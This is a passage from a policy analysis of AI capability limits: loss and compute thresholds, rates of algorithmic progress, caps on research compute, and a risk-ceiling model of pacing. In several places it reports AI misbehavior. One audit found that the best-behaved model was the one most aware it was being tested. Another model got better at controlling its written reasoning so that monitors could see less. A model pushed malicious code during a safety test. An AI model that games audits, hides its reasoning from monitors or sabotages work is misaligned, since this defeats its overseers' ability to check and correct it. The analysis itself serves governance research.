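Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect the effects of large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to score OpenAI's models, and Faisal and 机器之心 report the results.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
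|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss will have at least a certain level of capability, but a model with a high loss could be just as capable.

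That is a problem for a limit, which has to rule out dangerous models, not merely identify capable ones. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a loss limit might come too late, though it could still slow further progress.

The second drawback is that developers could easily make their pretraining losses look worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the size of the adjustments shrinks towards the end of training, or adding other goals to next-token prediction. A developer could also build a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, and then the usual loss might not apply. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it.

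Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives that token a probability of zero and its loss is infinite, but it could still do almost any job. A very low probability would also make the model look weaker than it is. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. Each such token has a loss of 20.7, and together they add about 0.10 to the average. A model that would have scored 0.70 now scores 0.80, which makes it look about eight months behind at OpenAI's recent pace. Light training afterwards could restore the missing letter.

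An auditor who looked at the losses token by token would notice this trick immediately. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data. Sometimes the developer might have an honest reason for the change. For example, a company may start training its models to predict several tokens at once because it has found that this works better.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most measures. The disagreement is partly about whether companies want a low or a high loss. A low loss is hard to get without a model that predicts well, so loss is a trustworthy measure when companies want to show progress. A limit gives them a reason to show less progress, and a good model can easily have a high loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even when nobody manipulates the loss, the model with the lower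 perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. A model that is usually right but badly overconfident when wrong can have a higher loss than a cautious model that is right less often.

The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining alone could make development more dangerous. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, and might move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage to avoid the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning. If one of them rewards the wrong behavior, heavy training can strengthen that behavior. Pretraining has a simpler goal, and in Kaplan's experience, stronger pretrained models learn more general lessons from alignment training.

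Kaplan supports this with four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. From weakest to strongest pretraining, the scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This agrees with the other evidence that larger models do not misbehave more often. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have been the best at behaving well for an audit.

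Pachocki, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan responds that the models that do the monitoring can also improve as pretraining does. Better monitors help if there is evidence of misbehavior to find, such as in a model's actions, but they can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down.

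Settling this would require comparing two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and the other with heavy reinforcement learning. Neither side has done this, and Kaplan's four models do not allow it because they differ in capability as well as pretraining.

### Using more than one measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures. The first is a general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, taken after post-training. The second tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third tracks how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, would check the results on unreleased models.

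Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a developer who lowers its own score must either sell a worse product or lie about the result. This argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use, since the company could make them underperform on the test without disappointing any customer. His alternative therefore depends on evaluators with real access to the models. Scores on the index are also not always comparable. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup, which may have made the gap look larger than it is.

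Limits on loss and an index work better together, provided that crossing either limit is enough to stop a model. Suppose a rule forbids a loss below 0.87 or an index score above 145. It would permit GPT-4.5 and stop o3, whereas a limit of 0.89 on loss alone would wrongly stop GPT-4.5 and permit o3. If a new model had a loss of 0.85, the rule would stop it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning could add to its abilities. A rule that stopped only models that crossed both limits would permit o3 and every other model that got its ability mainly from reinforcement learning.

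Larsen and colleagues support even a limit on loss alone, if a reasonable outside body judges compliance. They expect that people would notice the worst manipulation and could then improve the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could catch up very quickly once it ended. None of the measures here prevents that, because they all apply to models and not to the research behind them.

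Training compute is the practical choice for an authority that can inspect only data centers, provided the limit includes a safety margin for everything compute doesn't capture. If the authority can also place evaluators inside companies, it can use loss and capability tests, which measure the danger more directly.

| Measure | Fit with capability | When it is available | Who can check it | Cheap way around it |
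|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Loose | Before training | Anyone with the weights | Divide the work among several models |
| Active parameters | Loose | Before training | Anyone with the weights and code | Add more experts |
| Training compute | Loose, and changes as methods improve | Before training | Auditors with records of chips and electricity | Use synthetic data, or more computation at the time of use |
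| Pretraining loss | Good before post-training, poor after it | During pretraining | Auditors with the pretrained model and shared test data | Raise the loss on purpose, or add reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Closest, until the tests wear out | After post-training | Evaluators with full access to the model | Underperform on the tests |
| Tests of one danger | Close for that danger only | After post-training | Specialists with full access to the model | Underperform, or keep the ability out of the tested version |

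## What capability a limited model gives up

The capability lost to a limit is the gap between the best model a developer may build and the best one it would otherwise have built. That gap is fairly easy to estimate for the day the limit starts. At the pace of progress up to 2025, cutting training compute to a tenth would set a developer back by about eight months. Changes in the gap after that are harder to estimate, because better training methods let developers do more each year with the same compute, and estimates of how fast those methods improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

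### What a smaller model loses in prediction

A scaling law gives a first estimate of how much worse a model predicts text when a limit makes it smaller. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes such laws as a guide to dividing a compute budget between parameters and text. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to the results of more than 400 training runs:

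L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for this model. Under a limit of 7 billion parameters, a model trained on the same text would have a loss of about 2.04. But the smaller model needs a tenth of the compute for each token, so the developer could train it on ten times as much text with the same total compute. Its loss would then be about 1.96, which reverses almost four-fifths of the increase in loss.

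The formula turned out to be slightly wrong. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts, found that the formula fitted them poorly, and published a corrected version:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

| Model | Loss, original formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
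| 7 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 7 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.96 | 2.03 |

The correction makes a parameter limit harder to offset. With it, ten times as much text closes a little over two-fifths of the gap in loss between the smaller and larger models. Even unlimited text would leave the smaller model with a loss of about 2.00, so it could never match the larger one. A developer that has enough text can still offset part of a parameter limit with little extra compute, because the compute saved on the smaller model can go toward training on the extra text. Weng classes the Chinchilla formula among laws for unlimited data and treats scarce data separately.

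A limit on training compute is harder to offset because training on more text also uses compute. With a tenth of Chinchilla's compute, the best split between parameters and text gives a loss of 2.03 under the original formula and 2.05 under the corrected one. These losses are about 0.08 to 0.10 higher than the full-sized model's.

### From prediction to ability

A regulator can't tell which abilities a limited model has lost from a 0.1 rise in loss alone. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy for both the limited model and a larger one. The larger model's advantage may come from a few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works.

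A small difference in accuracy per step can also make a large difference to the success rate on long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 37% of the time.

Test scores are uneven for a similar reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a score as

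score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep the curve is. On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose α is 5. On a test of difficulty 2.5, GPT-4.5 would score 11% and GPT-5 68%. Both would score above 99% on a test of difficulty 1 and close to zero on a test of difficulty 4. People who looked only at the first test would think that a limit between the two models cost a great deal, while the other two tests would show almost no cost.

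Because the relation between loss and ability also shifted in 2026, it is more useful to go from compute to capability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with three generations of Llama, a family of models from Meta. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes by the same method, so differences in compute explain most of the differences in capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. The capability that a limit takes away on its first day is therefore roughly

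0.168 × ln(compute without the limit / compute allowed)

For a tenfold cut, this comes to 0.39 units. The most capable models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the developer loses about eight months of progress. When calculated separately for each of the three Llama generations, the loss is between six and ten months. A hundredfold cut would double the loss, to about 17 months.

The loss can also be measured in METR's time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a horizon of about 2.8 hours instead of eight. Converting the 0.39 units into a time horizon gives a slightly larger loss, from eight hours to just under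 two.

These figures are probably too high for a limit that covers only pretraining. They come mostly from models that developers improved by enlarging pretraining, but reinforcement learning can now add a great deal of capability to a model of fixed size, as it did with OpenAI's o3. A developer under a pretraining limit would presumably spend more on reinforcement learning.

### How fast training methods improve

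Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The standard historical estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is about threefold. It covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues include post-training and estimate about 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a 95% confidence interval of twofold to 37-fold.

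*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other researchers published in December 2025, puts the rate at about sixfold. The paper takes each leading model's capability and subtracts the part that its training compute would explain at Llama's rate of 0.168. What remains measures the quality of the methods, and it rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

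The rate for Llama is in the exponent, so small errors in it have large effects on the estimated saving. The Llama 2 figure gives a fourfold saving, and the Llama 3.1 figure gives a twentyfold saving. Including statistical error widens the range to between no saving and a fiftyfold saving. The central estimate rises to ninefold if it is based on the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

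The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI estimated how much less compute later models need to match a capability that some model has already reached. It took a series of scores on an index of ten tests and, for each score, tracked the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Across the scores, the median reduction in compute is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

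Two Qwen models show how such a high figure can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly fortyfold reduction per year. However, the newer model writes many more tokens for each answer, which makes it more expensive to use. Part of the compute its developer saved in training is therefore spent running the model.

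MIRI's figure does not depend mainly on a few wasteful models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used so much compute for what they could do that almost any later model would look like a great improvement on them. But leaving both out only lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stays at 16-fold.

The scatter in the results is a bigger problem, because the saving is about twofold a year at one score and almost 30,000-fold at another. The method is also sensitive to errors in the estimates of training compute, since a model will appear to set a record if its compute is badly underestimated. Newer models may also have had more practice on the kinds of task in the index. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was a twentyfold saving, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and 200-fold.

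The gap between sixfold and sixtyfold exists partly because the studies measure different things. A developer catching up can train on the output of a more capable model, and it knows the goal is possible. MIRI counts models that learned from larger ones in this way, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude them.

Which rate applies under a limit depends on whether developers have larger models to learn from. If one country limits its developers while companies elsewhere publish larger models, the limited developers can learn from those, and MIRI's rate is the better guide. If the limit applies to every developer worldwide, progress should be closer to the lower estimates, at least once developers have learned what they can from large models built before the rule.

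### How far a limit has to fall

Suppose an authority wants to hold capability where a limit of 10^25 operations puts it today. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the limit after t years has to be

10^25 / gᵗ

| Yearly improvement | Source of the estimate | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
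| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

After two years, the highest and lowest limits in the table differ by a factor of 400. A legislature that wrote a schedule of reductions into law would largely be guessing between them. If it assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, the limit after two years would be four times too high. If it assumed sixtyfold progress instead, it would forbid many models no more capable than those it meant to allow.

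The rate of progress can also change. After the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024, growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% that October. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. An authority would therefore have to keep measuring the capability of models at the limit and adjust the limit to match.

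Lower limits are also harder to enforce. With chips that do 10^15 operations a second and training that uses 40% of that speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips 90 days. If the computation needed for the same capability falls sixfold each year, then two years later the limit would have to cover runs that need only about 90 chips. If it falls sixtyfold each year, a single chip could finish the run in 80 days. Inspectors can find a data center with thousands of chips but have little chance of finding one chip in an office.

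The authority could instead leave the limit unchanged. Suppose it allows a tenth of the compute that the largest training runs use today. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, developers could build a model as capable as today's best within the limit after about 15 months. A limit meant to prevent that capability would only have delayed it by that long.

Developers would still give up capability under the limit. On the scale above, better methods would add about 0.30 units a year to the best legal model, while a developer without a limit would gain 0.55 units a year from better methods and more compute together. The gap would grow from 0.39 units on the first day to 0.64 after a year and 0.89 after two. A fixed limit can thus sacrifice more capability over time while becoming less protective.

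A limit set for Yao's reasons would not lose its protection in this way, because it concerns size and not capability.

### What a limit of 10^26 would have stopped

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. On the same day, December 4, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude used and that much of the recent progress had come from better methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

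The disclosure lets us estimate the effect a limit of 10^26 would have had if a government had set one in 2023. It would have stopped nothing at first, because the frontier was still between 10^25 and 10^26 a year later. It would have begun to matter in 2025, when the largest runs probably passed 10^26. Most new Claude models would still have been legal in 2026.

"Most" leaves out some important models, however. In an online discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. If he is right, a limit set in 2023 would have stopped Claude Mythos 5, the model that pushed malicious code during AISI's test.

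A limit of 10^26 operations might have delayed models as capable as Claude Fable 5 only briefly. Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos 5, was released in June and scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, 机器之心 reports. If Opus 5.5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the limit would have delayed a score at Fable 5's level by about three months. If it used more, the delay could have been much longer. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded 10^26 operations.

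Nesov also sketched how better methods could bring such a model under the limit. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third. A developer could then barely match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, but would need more to match the later Fable 5.2. These are guesses about one company's models, but they show that a limit can block a particular model and then allow an equally capable one within a year.

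Some 2026 models below 10^26 might not have existed under the limit, because they may have been trained on the output of larger models. Nesov suspects that one version of Opus was trained partly on the output of a Mythos model, which would not have existed if the limit had been in force since 2023. But developers who could not make larger models would have had more reason to look for efficient methods, and might have found some of them sooner.

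McCandlish concluded that rules should be based on what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research, as well as on the size of single training runs. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as an incident that a threshold of 10^26 operations did not cover. Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

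### When less compute also slows research

Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test new methods, generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning. If a limit also reduced the compute available for experiments, methods would improve more slowly than assumed in the table above, and the limit would hold back capability for longer.

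Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this effect. It has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A. In the second, A improves only through experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, the time horizon then grows in proportion to that total:

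growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of research compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The researchers applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Under the old trend, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed would fall after the slowdown begins.

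The researchers checked this result in two ways. When they added human labor as a second input to research, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed diminishing returns to compute, which their data weakly support, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

These forecasts are about a slowdown in all research compute, and a limit on single training runs would slow progress less. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute have grown at nearly the same rate. Given the exponent of 0.454, training compute explains about 45% of the growth in the time horizon, and better methods explain the other 55%. A limit that stopped training runs from growing but left experiments alone would therefore remove a little under half of the progress. The time horizon would double about every 13 months, compared with every seven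 months from 2019 to 2025.

Other estimates of the share that comes from better methods are similar or higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes 54% of the yearly gain to better methods. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of AI research, suggests 60% to 80%. The higher the share, the less a limit on single runs would slow progress.

The main reason to doubt the model of Whitfill and colleagues is that it assumes compute is the only scarce input to research. This rules out a case that worries many people, in which AI systems quickly improve their own methods on a fixed stock of chips. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the assumption some support. It estimates that AI had made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but had sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because experiments still need compute. But AI has since taken on more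 of the research, and systems that chose better experiments would get more out of each chip.

The low training compute of the 2026 Claude models doesn't refute the model either. A company can keep each training run below 10^26 while spending far more on experiments, and the model predicts that those experiments will produce better methods. It would be evidence against the model if methods kept improving at the same rate after research compute stopped growing, but that has not yet happened at any leading developer.

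Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide because some methods bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts. The method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Developers who discovered it while their runs were small would gain more from it as the runs grew. Under a limit, the runs would stay the same size, so the gain would not increase.

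Davidson explains how a company could measure whether the computation saved by better training methods depends on the scale of training. Suppose it trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the 2026 methods appear to reduce the computation needed 3.3-fold. The company could then use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the reduction at the original scale is 2.5-fold. To offset two years of such savings, an authority would have to lower its limit 11-fold at the first rate but only about sixfold at the second.

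These numbers are invented too. Davidson guesses that the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether savings depend on scale. The effect would matter more for a limit set far below the current frontier, since developers would also lose part of the savings from existing methods. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at a fixed size, which an authority would need to decide how quickly to lower a limit.

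## Limiting the pace of research instead of the size of models

A limit on single training runs leaves a company free to use its other chips for experiments, and the methods it discovers can then raise capability past the limit. Several 2026 proposals therefore would slow research instead of limiting model size. Their supporters call this pacing, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. Pacing sacrifices time and services, and its safety benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

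### Capping the share of compute that goes to capability research

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, offers four options. A government could order a temporary pause, during which all compute would go to serving customers. It could make companies reserve minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. It could let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Or it could require each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, below a ceiling of, say, 1% a month.

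Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so under the second option companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got for free.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, and a procedure for checking compliance. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or model involved. It then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to identify which jobs are capability research. Any job that helps capability counts, even if it also helps safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an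 estimate of the error, and an outside auditor verifies the report.

Their example shows how a company might move its compute.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
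| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the company's share falls from 66% to 20%.

Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company did not count as capability research, chosen at random with odds in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute for such uncounted projects actually went to capability research, the sample would include at least one capability project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%, but there would be a new sample every two weeks. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest, so the proposal would have companies publish them where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial reports.

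Larsen and Dean do not think this basic procedure could enforce a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat, for example by mislabeling research or running it on someone else's chips. They expect additional auditing measures to hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows.

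Auditors also have to confirm that they know about all of the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that almost any rule on AI research needs this check, since a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that auditors don't know about. For chips that they do know about, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared.

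### How long a cap would delay progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of the company's compute divides its research compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. From then on, it has the research compute it would otherwise have had 13 months earlier, so its progress falls at most about 13 months behind. The delay then stops growing unless the government lowers the cap. The delay would be about twice as long if compute doubled only once a year.

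*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) also recommends a hard cap on research compute. It describes taxes on AI output, bans on new data centers and six-month pauses in training as unattractive by themselves. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap to be about as good as, or slightly better than, a rule that companies use only older models for research. Ideally, they would combine the two. California's SB 27 would do so from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

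In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game. He would follow them with safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and then with limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

### How Gan's model works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of pacing, estimates how much extra time could improve safety. In the model, a regulator makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because by then a rival could have caught up.

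The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of every later model:

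hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The hazard is a monthly rate, so if it stays at 0.01 for a year, the chance of catastrophe in that year is about 11%. The danger from running a model builds up while it is in use, but the danger from advancing capability depends on how far it advances, not on how fast. Slowing down therefore adds to the danger from running models, and helps only if researchers use the time to increase S.

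The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and the group offered them only as an example. It supposed that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Strict risk assessments would lower the chance to 40%, and a rival would need about a year to catch up. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan assumed that the fall from 75% to 40% came from a 12-month pause at the start. On that assumption, a month of safety research at its usual 5% share reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

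Gan sets the risk ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The work needed to bring it under the ceiling is then

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57

log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 halvings

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months each ≈ 17 months

The 2.9-month figure assumes that all compute goes to safety research. The developer has 30 months before the deadline (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), but also has to build the stronger models in that time.

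In Gan's solution, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then the developer's compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety. This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and reduces the value of services to customers over five years by 13%. The 8% assumes that safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan estimated, which is the lowest level at which the plan meets both promises. At the estimated productivity, the risk is 2%.

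The 13% loss makes the plan look easier than it would be, because customers get nothing for 30 months. The loss is small over five years only because compute grows so fast that, at full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years. A company with no customers for 30 months would need someone else to pay for its chips.

Gan calculates the value of services as if no catastrophe occurred. If a catastrophe ended them, research at full speed would deliver less than a third of their five-year value on average, while the plan would deliver about 85% at the estimated productivity.

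### If safety research is less productive

A regulator who has to keep both promises needs to know how unproductive safety research might be, because the time required is inversely proportional to its productivity.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's estimate | Months of all-out safety research needed | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | Yes, for 4.1% of five-year services |
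| 69% | 25 | Yes, for 13% of five-year services |
| 60% | 29 | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 | No |
| 25% | 69 | No |

In the first row, the regulator can rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, so the developer can end pure safety research after 7.5 months and then give 39% of its compute to customers. This still leaves an 8% risk. With better evidence about productivity, the developer would thus have to give up much less.

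A risk ceiling alone protects much less than one would expect from the 8% figure. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan also simulates a developer that works normally until it reaches the ceiling, at about month 13, and only then slows down and moves research compute to safety. The risk in that case is 64.5%, even if safety research is as productive as estimated. Fixing the shares from the start, at 25% of compute for safety and 7.7% for capability research, causes the same year of delay but lowers the risk to about 16%. Most of the benefit comes from doing safety research early, so that it protects every later model.

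This matters for Larsen and Dean's cap because their rule does not require the freed compute to go to any particular use. In their example, most of it goes to customers, and all research other than capability research gets 11%. A cap combined with a minimum for safety research would be closer to the policy that does well in Gan's simulations.

With fixed shares, the finish date doesn't depend on how productive safety research is, but the risk can be higher than anyone intended. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, because the developer spends longer running dangerous models. With a ceiling, the delay grows instead. If safety research is half as productive as estimated, the developer in Gan's simulation finishes 25 months late. If the risk at full speed would still be 75%, slowing down at the ceiling raises it to 82%.

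The best time to slow down is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the period is worth more because smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start date moves to about month nine only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete as models advance. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one, so choosing the wrong date would add little risk.

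Losing that knowledge would do more harm to the plan that starts with a year of safety research. If half the knowledge were lost by the end, the plan could not achieve both of its promised results, even if safety research were exactly as productive as Gan estimated.

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan mentions a forecast of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median researcher gave 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk does not change the productivity the regulator needs, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion, but it does mean that the same sacrifice removes less risk. If full speed carried a 5% risk, the same plan would lower it to about 0.3% and would still give up 13% of five-year services.

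### Whether rivals would catch up

Gan does not model the rival, so the 12-month deadline is only as reliable as the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer, about a year, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American methods and on the output of American models as training data. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

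In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers American chips a greater advantage than the lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Haste can also cause delays. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

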